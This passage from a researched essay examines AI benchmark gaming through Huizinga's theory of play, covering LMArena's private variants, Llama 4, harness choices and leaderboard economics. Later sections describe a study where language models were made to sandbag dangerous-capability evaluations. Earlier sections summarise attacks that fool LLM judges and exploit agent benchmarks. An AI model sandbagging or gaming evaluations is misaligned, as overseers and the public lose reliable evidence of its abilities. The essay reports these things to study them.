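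The same arithmetic fits the critics' experiment, in which two identical models received ratings 17 points apart. With a standard error of about 10 points, two such ratings differ by 11 points on average, and a developer who keeps the higher one gains about six points on average without improving the model. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, but the overlap supports the critics' case because it means chance could explain the gap.

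LMArena had a better argument against the critics' simulation, which claimed a gain of 100 points from 20 variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the researchers had simply drawn random numbers with a spread they chose themselves. A larger spread produces a larger gain. The paper's fuller account now describes simulated contests instead, so the researchers seem to have revised the simulation, which may explain why the paper gives two different gains.

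A fresh test separates luck from the real differences in quality that LMArena wants its tests to find. Let the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around the average of their family. The winner's measured rating then exceeds that average by $c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. If the developer tests the winner again on new votes only, the luck disappears, and the part that remains on average is the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. For 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

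| Spread of true ratings ($\tau$) | Winner's lead over the average in the first test | Lead in a fresh test | Lost luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the variants really differ, the less of the winner's lead is luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two slightly different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 points, with nine other models between them. Nobody can tell from a single round of votes how much of that 38-point gap came from the difference between the variants.

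The correction works fully only if the new votes replace the old ones. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 from the private test, half of the luck remains in the score. That share shrinks as more votes arrive, but the publicity around a launch comes early.

Collecting new votes does not correct for a model's real ability to please voters. The special version of Llama 4 would probably have done well in a second test, because visitors did prefer its answers. The problem was that customers received a different model.

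### What Arena changed and what it refused

Critics had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants per developer. Arena agreed to neither, and in mid-2025 LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* made the practice the critics wanted to restrict an explicit right.

Arena conceded other points. From June 2025 it kept a public list of retired models. In its first reply it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived, but only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule now covers every model Arena has tested anonymously, but it no longer specifies the number of votes. Arena also now requires at least one public model in every contest and normally shows all public models equally often, with exceptions for users' benefit.

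Arena seems to have scaled back one concession. In its 2025 policy, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. In its current policy, it promises only "portions of our data", although it says anyone can still audit the rankings.

Arena accepted changes to how it labels and collects scores on the leaderboard but refused to publish what developers do before they officially enter, which is roughly the pattern DeDeo's theory predicts. But the refusal also protects the commercial secrets of the developers, who are Arena's customers. The prediction was about resistance from the developers themselves, and there is no public record of what they told Arena.

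### An adapted harness on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest reasoning test. It used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's rules provide for separate results on the two kinds of harness, so OpenAI broke no rule and there was nothing to uncover. ARC Prize verified the higher score instead of penalising it.

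Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Astra trails Fable when both use the standard harness, but appears to be 21 points ahead when its adapted score is compared with Fable's standard one.

A gap of 30 points is not unusual. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching harnesses on Terminal-Bench lowered the same OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points. Most of that gap closed when the researchers gave the model more time for each task. Whether time also explains Astra's gap is unknown.

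### Repairs that punished nobody

Organisers also repair tests when no one is to blame. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The auditors corrected them and released version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, but the ranking hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.958). People who cared only about the contest would have had little reason to make these repairs. This favours concern for measurement over play as the explanation, although the defects were mistakes in the tasks and not tricks that entrants had exploited.

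Some benchmarks cannot be repaired. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix faults in real software, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats the retirement as the most visible sign of a wider problem with contamination and wrong answer keys. Ganhotra proposes requiring each leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of checks for leaked questions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The proposal does not penalize developers.

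### The cases against the predictions

| Case | Penalty | New rules | Accuser | Boasting or apology | Resisted reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | Request to stay out for a year; team leader fired | Closer monitoring | Organisers, perhaps after a tip | Apology | None known |
| PetFinder, exposed 2020 | Disqualification, lifetime ban, lost job | None known | Competitor in sixth place | Apology | None known |
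| OB-1, 2026 | Removal from the leaderboard | New submission process | Maker of a former leader | Apology | None known |
| Llama 4, 2025 | None for Meta on Arena; staff reportedly sidelined | Tested and released models must match | Researchers who read Meta's documentation | Meta advertised the score and half disclosed the method | None known |
| Private variants on Arena, 2025 | None | Explicit permission, with preliminary scores | Cohere staff and academics | Neither | Arena refused to cap variants or publish withdrawn scores |
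| Astra's harness, 2026 | None | None | None known | Open disclosure | None known |

None of these cases involves someone who openly rejected a leaderboard, so they can't show whether such a person would be punished more or less harshly than a cheat. They do show that the field doesn't always go easy on an exposed cheat. Two people lost their jobs, and one of them can never compete on Kaggle again.

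The cases best support the prediction that organisers change the rules more readily than they punish. In the two cases that involved a gap in the rules, Llama 4 and the private variants, Arena rewrote its policy and penalised nobody. But one organisation made both decisions, within a few months and under the same public pressure, so they are close to a single observation.

The cases give less support to the idea that accusers come from the margins. Monk Z's agent had twice held first place, Minixhofer had finished near the top, and Cohere was a competitor with a grievance. Only Monk Z was clearly an established rival at the top of the leaderboard. But competitors know where to look for gaming and have a reason to look, and DeDeo's argument leaves out both factors.

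Nobody in these cases boasted of cheating as Wansink boasted of his methods, so the prediction about boasters remains untested. Apologising did not obviously help, since Wu and Pleskov both apologised and lost their jobs, while Meta, whose offence was more ambiguous, faced no sanction on Arena. The evidence on resisted reforms comes only from Arena.

Gaming led to exclusion when it secretly broke a clear rule, and this simpler pattern fits the cases better than any of the five predictions. Baidu's team gained its advantage on ImageNet by taking many scores and using the best, which private testing on Arena also allows. The statistical benefit was similar in kind, but ImageNet had a written limit, and the team used false accounts to get round it. Arena had no limit and later confirmed that it wanted none. The pattern is consistent with a theory of play, since players may care more about the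 rules than about accuracy, but also with any account in which people punish what they can prove.

These six cases cannot settle which account is right. They are included because they are famous or well documented, and severe punishments make news. They leave out cheating that nobody discovered and cases that organisers settled by private email. They also differ in organiser, decade and the amount of money at stake, so no two differ in only one respect. A fairer test would need one leaderboard's complete record of suspected violations, including minor ones, with the evidence and response for each. Terminal-Bench's short public list is a start on such a record.

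## How the field treats people who reject the leaderboard

Huizinga's most distinctive prediction is that a community treats people who deny a game's worth more harshly than people who cheat at it. Two of the cheats, Ren Wu and Pavel Pleskov, lost their jobs when they were exposed. The best-documented critics of leaderboards seem to have suffered nothing comparable, and several have published in respected venues. But few of them are spoilsports in Huizinga's sense, since they neither leave the game nor openly break its rules while others are playing. Most dispute what people infer from a score, or show that a test is weak so that someone will repair it.

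### Critics who keep the tests but drop the contest

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares popular benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is said to hold everything in the world. The puppet Grover walks through oddities such as the Carrot Room and finally opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset cannot measure a general ability, such as understanding language, just as a building cannot contain the world.

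People who reject the leaderboard object on grounds of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures. GLUE, a set of English language tasks, was supposed to test general language understanding. Its creators chose the tasks from 30 suggestions gathered by informally asking colleagues, and ruled some out for practical reasons such as licensing. ImageNet's categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", and 45% of its pictures in 2011 came from the United States and about 1% from China. A high score on such a collection is a real result, but it does not justify a claim like Microsoft's in January 2021 that beating humans on GLUE's successor was an important milestone toward general AI.

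Raji and colleagues approve of benchmarks for narrow practical tasks, such as transcribing speech, but reject treating benchmarking as a contest. They write that it is "not about winning a contest but more about surveying a landscape". They recommend studying broader abilities with other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributed.

Raji and colleagues argue that every benchmark reflects the choices of the people who made it. This comes close to one part of Huizinga's description of the spoilsport, who reveals the "relativity and fragility" of the play-world by withdrawing from it. But publishing a critical paper doesn't withdraw anyone from the competition. Two of the paper's five authors worked at Google Research, so they were arguably insiders, but Google went on competing.

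The field received the paper well. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted an early version in 2020. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft call the paper's definition of a benchmark "frequently cited" and adopt it. Raji later joined a large group that reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, and NeurIPS published the review in 2025.

*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (2024), a peer-reviewed article in the journal *Patterns*, would go further in ending the contest. It accepts the critics' case against leaderboards but argues that the critics have confused leaderboards with benchmarks. A fairness leaderboard encourages developers to compete for the "most fair" model, which cannot exist because different uses raise different concerns. A bank may worry most about wrongly refusing loans to one group, and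 a hospital about missing an illness in another. The article therefore recommends collecting benchmarks into suites that show the trade-offs without ranking the models.

The proposal would keep benchmarks as tests but end the competition on them. Nobody could win any more, so people who were protecting a game should have resented the idea, yet it passed peer review at a journal. That is weak evidence of how competitors felt, however, because the reviewers may not have competed on any leaderboard.

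### Critics who beat a test to expose it

Human voters are slow and expensive, so some benchmarks use one language model to judge the answers of others. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three such benchmarks with a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Simple texts containing self-praise or a request for a vote won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A text designed to confuse the judging model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The null model also beat the best verified scores on the other two benchmarks, though on one only by 83.0 to 82.6.

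Zheng and colleagues had assumed that the test questions were secret, so hiding them would not have stopped the attack. They tried two defences, rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out strange text, and neither was reliable. They published the method and called for better protection against cheating, whereas a cheat would have given the program a product name and advertised its score. The International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading venue, gave their paper an oral presentation in April 2025, an honour that most accepted papers do not receive.

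Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have done similar work on benchmarks for AI agents. The journalist Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, described their first audit in April and treated it as a useful warning. By May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had tested ten benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. They used the 219 flaws they found, along with earlier incidents, to develop guidance for benchmark designers, including a checklist of 30 questions. They also repaired four of the benchmarks, which reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

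Both this team's study and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) kept within limits that the researchers set themselves. Wang and colleagues used only the official way of starting a test and only information that a model could see during it, because they regarded anything more as cheating. *Leaderboard Hacking* shows that strategic voting can move models up or down a ranking based on users' preferences. The study used a dataset smaller than Arena's and, for ethical reasons, did not try to change any live ranking. The team published its methods so that organisers could prepare before someone used them in secret.

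These researchers act as umpires when they find a weakness and as rule-makers when they write a checklist. They show how benchmarks can be gamed so that others can guard against it. They are not cheats, because they hide nothing and claim no place on a leaderboard. They are also not spoilsports, because they do not disrupt a contest in progress or urge anyone to leave it.

The critics' results damage the illusion that Huizinga thought players needed. If a program that ignores every question can take first place, first place looks less impressive. Competitors may forgive this because the critics also want to repair the test, which would make winning it worth more. Or competitors may mind, since an oral presentation reflects the conference's opinion of a paper, not that of the developers whose scores have lost value.

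Critics who accuse a particular organisation have met more resistance. LMArena publicly disputed the findings of "The Leaderboard Illusion", but its critics were not expelled from the field. A conference accepted the paper, and LMArena adopted some of the changes it proposed.

### Competitors who decline to play

Competitors who openly refuse to play are the closest match to Huizinga's spoilsport, but they are rare. In December 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, told the newsletter Sources, "None of these benchmarks are real." He argued that a real comparison would require every developer to use the same training data and nobody to see the tests in advance. Sources called his position contrarian but convenient, because the previous version of Nova, Amazon's main model, ranked 79th on LMArena at the time.

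The reporter's comment recalls the boys in Huizinga's example, who assume that anyone who drops out of a game does not dare to play. A low-ranked competitor who calls the leaderboard worthless invites the same suspicion. Still, one sceptical sentence from a journalist is a very mild penalty, and readers have good reason to discount a criticism that excuses the critic's own result. Prasad was also asking to improve the game through stricter common rules.

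OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Buntz reported this as evidence against the benchmark and did not suggest that OpenAI was avoiding defeat. The comparison with Amazon is imperfect, because OpenAI offered data as well as an opinion. OpenAI had also released the benchmark itself, so it was acting partly as an organiser, and it kept competing on other benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3.

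Most who abstain do so more quietly. A company that announces a model without any benchmark scores, as some did in 2025, does not call the contest worthless, so under Huizinga's theory its rivals have little reason to be angry.

A model can also be hard to rank when its developer does not object to rankings. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Because of its safeguards, the model refused some test prompts and passed others to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testers could not always tell which model they were scoring. Anthropic had not rejected the contest, though the missing results may look like a refusal to take part. Its later Fable 5.2 has a score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

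No leading developer appears to have left the rankings altogether and declared them worthless, so the prediction from Huizinga's theory still lacks its ideal test case. Developers may fear the reaction, as the theory suggests, or they may find a high rank too useful to give up.

### Reformers more often than founders

Huizinga thought that play was prominent in everything done by heretics, revolutionaries and other spoilsports of serious life. He also thought they were strongly inclined to form groups, and that they sometimes made a new community with its own rules. If benchmark critics behaved like this, they would leave and set up rival contests.

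Most critics have written rules for the existing contests rather than abandoning them. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), for example, presents RULER, a method that corrects each score for the luck involved in reaching its rank and groups models into tiers when the data cannot separate them. Across 14 benchmarks, RULER corrected the top score by more than one percentage point in seven and put several models in the top tier in 12. Most of the contests therefore lose their sole winner and much of their suspense, but developers can still try to climb the ranking.

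*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) moves further from a common game by offering an interactive tool that lets users give more weight to the questions they care about. The paper reports that the order of models on LMArena varies substantially with the kind of question, with sharp differences in mathematics and data processing. A programmer and a novelist could therefore get different winners from the same votes. But a ranking that each person adjusts alone has no opponents and no shared victory, so it does not create a community in Huizinga's sense.

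Arena fits his remark better, since its founders created a contest with its own judges and rules. By 2025 it was established enough to have its own critics. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a complaint that voting platforms of this kind are falsely marketed as democratic, while companies use the public's unpaid judgements to improve their products. Huizinga includes innovators among his spoilsports, but there is no sign that anyone cast out Arena's founders before they built it.

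Branford and Kraft offer a more practical explanation of why critics build benchmarks. They argue that researchers with other goals must either chase the established benchmarks or build competing ones, and that a new benchmark gains recognition more easily if it resembles those it opposes. Researchers working on a less widely used language, for instance, may have to show that their system wins on a familiar kind of test before others notice it. If this is right, critics who create new benchmarks are still taking part in the game.

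### Praise without change, and costs that nobody records

Researchers can praise a critic without changing what they do. *The Benchmark Trap*, by Branford and Kraft, observes that growing awareness of benchmarks' faults does not seem to have made them less important, especially in promoting language models. The paper does not measure this, but the 2025 review that Raji co-authored gives it some support. More than half of the 445 benchmarks reviewed used a contested definition of the ability they tested or gave no definition. Slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that ability. Raji and colleagues had raised the same problem four years earlier, although these figures alone cannot show whether benchmarks were even worse before then.

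The effect of a criticism seems to depend on what people would have to change in response. Designers can fix a fault in a scoring program without changing anyone's ambitions. No such fix would meet the demand made by Raji and colleagues, because companies would have to stop presenting a score on a few tasks as evidence of general ability.

Huizinga thought that exposing a game's weaknesses threatens the game itself. Critics have exposed the weaknesses of benchmarks many times and been praised for it, but developers have kept competing, which counts against his prediction. Lotteries also continue after mathematicians publish the odds. Perhaps competitors do not need to believe that a ranking is accurate, as long as they expect other people to act on it.

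A more serious difficulty is that the visible critics may be unrepresentative, since researchers usually need some standing in a field before they can publish attacks on it. Branford and Kraft argue that refusing to compete on benchmarks is likely to carry "significant professional costs", and that colleagues may not even recognise the alternative work as an achievement. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described powerlessness as a form of oppression, to argue that a researcher can be skilled and busy but have no say over the standards others use to judge their work. If a doctoral student left the usual benchmark table out of a paper on principle and a conference rejected it, nobody would record the rejection as the punishment of a spoilsport.

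This is the best remaining argument for Huizinga's prediction, but it rests on reasoning and examples, not data on careers. It also creates a problem for his whole theory, because his first condition is that play is free, and researchers who would lose their careers by stopping are not very free. Strong evidence that the field punishes people who refuse to compete would also be evidence that leaderboard competition is not play. Huizinga might reply that boys who call a dropout a coward are still playing, but the dropout does not lose his livelihood by going home.

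A reviewer may reject a student's paper that has no benchmark results simply because it gives no way to tell whether the method works, not to punish the student for rejecting the leaderboard. An experiment could distinguish these motives by giving two groups of reviewers the same paper without a benchmark table. One group would see a note that the student had run out of computing time, and the other a note that benchmarks are worthless. If the second group judged the paper more harshly, they would be penalising the student for rejecting the game, as Huizinga predicts.

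## What changes when scores decide funding, deployment and law

Huizinga's condition that play brings no material profit still allows a prize for winning, such as the $10,000 first prize in a Kaggle contest. A customer who buys a model because it ranks first, however, is paying for work the model has yet to do, and treats the rank as evidence that it will do the work well.

Money therefore doesn't settle whether a leaderboard contest is play. Who acts on the scores, and what they think the scores mean, matters more.

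### Arena's customers and investors

The best-documented income from leaderboards goes to an organiser, Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Customers also receive samples of the underlying feedback so that they can check the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By December the service's income had reached a rate of $30 million a year. In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the rate had passed $100 million. He admitted elsewhere that customers pay for what they use, as The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports. The income could therefore fall quickly.

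Arena's valuation rose with its sales. The May 2025 figures below are estimates based on later reports, and the October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

| Funding announced | Amount raised | Valuation | Yearly rate of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | About $100 million | About $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
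| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

Some of Arena's customers are companies it ranks, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's report on the January funding. When LMArena announced its first funding, it promised to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space". People doubt that it can keep that promise for the reason given in the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

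Credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose debt they rate, have long faced the same doubt. Payment does not prove favouritism, and Arena has a commercial reason to stay neutral because customers would not pay for a ranking that nobody trusted. But a company has less reason than a volunteer organiser to punish a contestant if that contestant is a good customer. Angelopoulos also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for improving models. Some developers may therefore buy evaluations partly to learn what Arena's voters like, which can help them raise their rank without making their models more useful for other work.

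Design Arena, a younger company, runs a business similar to Arena's. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the company's yearly revenue reached $60 million in July 2026, mostly from leading AI laboratories, which pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and launch-day benchmarking.

It is less clear how much a high rank adds to a developer's own funding. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, and TechCrunch credits Arena with influencing "funding, launches, and PR cycles", but neither gives an example of an investor who paid more because of a rank. Developers' spending on scores is indirect evidence that they expect a return. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI,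 an earlier version of ARC Prize's reasoning test.

### Betting on a ranking

People can also make money from a ranking without building or buying a model. Polymarket, a website where users trade on future events, has markets where they can bet on which company has the best AI model. *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) introduced these markets to readers of a gambling site.

商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the terms of a similar contract on the exchange Kalshi. Traders bet on which company's model will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly rewrite the questions so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. The table at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026 decides the bet, and later corrections do not count. If a company without a contract comes first, all nine existing contracts become worthless.

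In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the table with 85.99 points, two more than OpenAI's best model. Traders were offering nearly 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if Anthropic wins. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, because they thought either company might release a stronger model before the deadline.

The bet fits Huizinga's description of play better than Arena does. It has a closing time, fixed rules and suspense, and everyone takes part by choice. Suppose LiveBench's organisers discovered on 2 January that the winning model had trained on the test questions. The traders who backed it would keep their money, since they had bet on what the table would show. A software company that had bought the model for its programmers would be worse off, because it had relied on a misleading table to judge how well the model writes code.

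Betting also gives more people a reason to try the strategic voting that *Leaderboard Hacking* examined. If a market paid out according to a leaderboard built from users' votes, a trader with no connection to any developer could profit from manipulating the rankings.

### How practitioners use scores

Buyers are harder to observe than traders. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks or why they had decided against them. Eight worked in research, three in policy and eight on products, with the product group including a nurse and a venture capitalist. The team labelled 521 passages from the transcripts by theme and based its conclusions on the themes that recurred.

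All the participants used scores to compare models, but a low score usually had more effect than a high one. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow", because it could end a project. A good result rarely secured a model's release. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Some people evidently did rely on scores to decide whether a model was ready, because a research scientist who worked on safety tests for a company's products became "very nervous" when colleagues told him a benchmark showed that it was.

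The team's labels suggest more reliance on scores than the developer's remark does. The team marked 10 passages as describing a decision made directly from a benchmark result, 14 in which a result influenced a decision, and 2 in which it had no influence. These are counts of passages, so one participant could account for several.

For researchers, a better score was already a success. The leader of an AI team said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't be published, and a doctoral student said that the goal in academia "is to just push the number higher". People working on products and policy also had to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier. A student who tested medical models had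 found that multiple-choice scores did not carry over to the clinic.

Many participants therefore built their own tests. One engineer kept his test data secret and used only model providers that agreed not to train on it. The venture capitalist said that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda" and considered benchmarks a poor guide to a young company's prospects.

This is the most direct evidence on how people use scores, but the sample is small. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, recommendations and social media, and few of them had rejected benchmarks. Participants may also have played down how much a headline number swayed them, to seem careful. None of the listed jobs was in purchasing. A small firm without engineers cannot easily build its own test, and may depend on public rankings much more than these specialists did.

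### Benchmarks in law

Legislators have started to give benchmarks an official role, most notably in the European Union's AI Act. According to Eriksson and colleagues, benchmarks will help establish whether high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15(2). They will also help decide, under Article 51(1) and Annex XIII, whether a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose a "systemic risk", a label that brings its developer extra duties. Articles 66(g) and 68(3) give the Act's advisory bodies a part in developing benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues also expect benchmarks to matter in the audits that EU and British law requires of the largest online platforms.

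These are expectations about how officials will apply the law, and the paper reports no case in which a gamed score misled a regulator. Eriksson and her colleagues mainly ask whether benchmarks are fit for such uses. They all work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but do not speak for the Commission. They started from the paper by Raji and colleagues on the "everything" benchmark, followed its references and later citations, and did the same for each relevant work they found. This led them to about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the weaknesses of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

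Eriksson and colleagues sorted the criticisms into nine groups, from poorly documented data to dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. Several of the findings they collected concern gaming or make it easier:

- Of 24 leading language model benchmarks that one team examined, only four came with the scripts needed to repeat the results.
- Of 30 models in another study, only nine came with a report on how far their training data overlapped with the test data.
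- In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a contest website had added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones.

The review concludes that benchmarks cannot be the main source of the assurances that policymakers want. It also warns against trusting a benchmark just because many papers cite it. It recommends a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy, and considers this more urgent than standardising benchmarks.

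The review leaves out most papers that propose new benchmarks and deliberately focuses on criticism. It is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it gives regulators no estimate of how many benchmarks are sound.

### The comparison with sport and chess

High stakes alone would not stop leaderboards from being games. Footballers earn fortunes, chess players compete for large prizes, and towns can suffer when a club is relegated. Huizinga thought professional sport had lost much of its playfulness, yet spectators still treat a match as a game and usually accept a hard but legal tackle.

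A benchmark score, like a football score, is the result of a contest, but developers also offer it as a measurement of something beyond the test, such as the ability to repair software or answer medical questions. Nobody offers a 2–1 football score as an estimate of how well the players would do another job. If the referee wrongly allowed the winners' second goal, the mistake harms the other team, its supporters and people who bet on it, all of whom had accepted that the referee decides. When a benchmark score is wrong as a measurement, it can harm a patient who has never heard of the benchmark.

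A correct score can be a misleading measurement even when nobody cheats. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that appeared to identify collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately. It had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% once the researchers removed images containing drains. The original score was correct as a count of matched labels, but it was badly misleading as a measure of how well the program could diagnose the condition, because a patient who still needs a diagnosis usually has no drain.

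One objection to drawing the line here is that sport has measurements too. A chess rating estimates a player's strength, and a golf handicap estimates how many strokes a golfer will need. But both predict performance in the same game, and the people who rely on them are mostly opponents and organisers who play by its rules. People inside a game can also be strict about its measurements, as golfers are when they resent anyone who loses on purpose to get a more generous handicap.

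Huizinga counted the court of justice as a playground, yet its verdicts are supposed to state what really happened, and it punishes witnesses who lie. A playground can therefore produce findings that outsiders rely on, though perhaps only if it is strict about deception. On this view, a leaderboard can still be a game when outsiders rely on its scores, but players can no longer excuse gaming by saying it concerns only them.

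The interviews by Hardy and colleagues suggest that an academic who needs to beat the previous best score can treat a benchmark score as the result of a contest, while a product engineer has to ask what it means for users. If people tolerate benchmark gaming because they see benchmarks as play, academics should tolerate it more than people who must put a model to use. The study did not ask participants how they judged gaming, so this remains a prediction.

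### From an inflated score to a buyer

Nobody appears to have traced a particular purchase to an inflated score. The following hypothetical case uses Arena's rating scale to show how an inflated score could cause harm.

A hypothetical developer, Elm, enters a specially tuned, chatty version of its model on a leaderboard, much as Meta did with Llama 4. This version scores 1,500 points and places fifth. The model Elm sells would have scored 1,400. A competitor, Fir, enters the model it sells and places sixth with 1,490.

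An insurer wants a model to draft replies to customers' letters. It cannot test hundreds of models, so it considers only the top five, which excludes Fir. It tries these five on 200 old letters. Two are too expensive, and two draft replies promising payments that the policies do not cover. Elm's model writes an acceptable reply to 160 of the letters, or 80%, and the insurer buys it.

Suppose Fir's model would have written 172 acceptable replies, or 86%. If the insurer receives 10,000 letters a month, it gets 2,000 faulty drafts instead of the 1,400 it would have got from Fir's model. Its staff catch most of them, but some of the 600 extra faulty drafts reach people waiting for money after a fire or a burglary.

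The insurer's own test was accurate, and the insurer did not rely on the leaderboard to judge the model's quality. The harm came earlier, when it used the inflated score to decide which models to test. A ranking can mislead even the cautious practitioners in the interview study in this way, because they seldom chose a model for its high score but did rule models out for low ones.

How much the buyer loses depends on the kind of gaming. On Arena's scale, voters would prefer Fir's model to the one Elm sells about 63% of the time. If Elm had instead tested 27 identical variants and published the highest score, an insurer that bought from it would lose very little on average. With a standard error of 10 points, the true rating of Elm's model would be about 1,480, and voters would prefer Fir's model only 51% of the time. Arena permits multiple variants but not special versions, so it is stricter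 about the practice that would hurt this buyer more.

### When a low score is welcome

Some tests measure abilities that a developer would prefer its model not to show. Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks under which a model's performance on dangerous tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, affects what precautions the company must take before release. A high score can delay a release or make it more expensive. Under the AI Act, strong capabilities can also bring a model under closer regulation.

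When a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities could block a model's release, its developer has an incentive to score low. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging, and Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study of it. The researchers instructed models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to hide dangerous knowledge, and found that the models could "selectively underperform on dangerous capability evaluations" while doing as well as before on harmless ones. The researchers were also able to train models to hide particular abilities or to aim for a chosen score. The study shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that any company has done it to get a model released.

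Selective reporting can also use luck to make a model look safer than it is. A developer that tested 27 identical versions of a model and reported only the lowest result would understate the danger by about two standard errors on average.

Rivals have much less reason to object to sandbagging than to an inflated score. If a developer cheats its way to fifth place, it pushes a rival down to sixth, and the rival has a reason to investigate. If the developer instead hides its model's knowledge of biological weapons, the rival loses no place in any ranking. This puts the public at risk, and they cannot inspect the model. Competition therefore does little to expose the kind of gaming that could do outsiders the most harm.

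Suits's types of player do not fit this case well either. A developer that sandbags resembles his trifler, who follows the rules without trying to win. But Burke and his friends on the golf course hide nothing, whereas sandbagging works only if evaluators believe the model did its best.

In public safety rankings, developers again want to place high. Alongside its October 2026 funding, Arena released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how far models depart from human values in real use. It covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. Such a ranking could reward developers for making their models more honest, but it could also reward them for making their models look honest to Arena's users. OpenAI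 and its competitors now have a commercial interest in which of these it rewards. Scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. Eriksson and colleagues cite this problem, which the researchers who identified it call "safetywashing".

### Has tolerance fallen as the stakes rose?

If people excuse gaming because it happens inside a game, they should excuse it less once others depend on the scores. There is some evidence of lower trust in benchmarks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's latest funding, says AI developers found this year that their models could score highly by playing to a benchmark's rules without having the matching ability. It adds that businesses are no longer satisfied with standard test results and want to know which model suits their own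 needs. The report names no developer or business, and its account closely matches what Arena sells.

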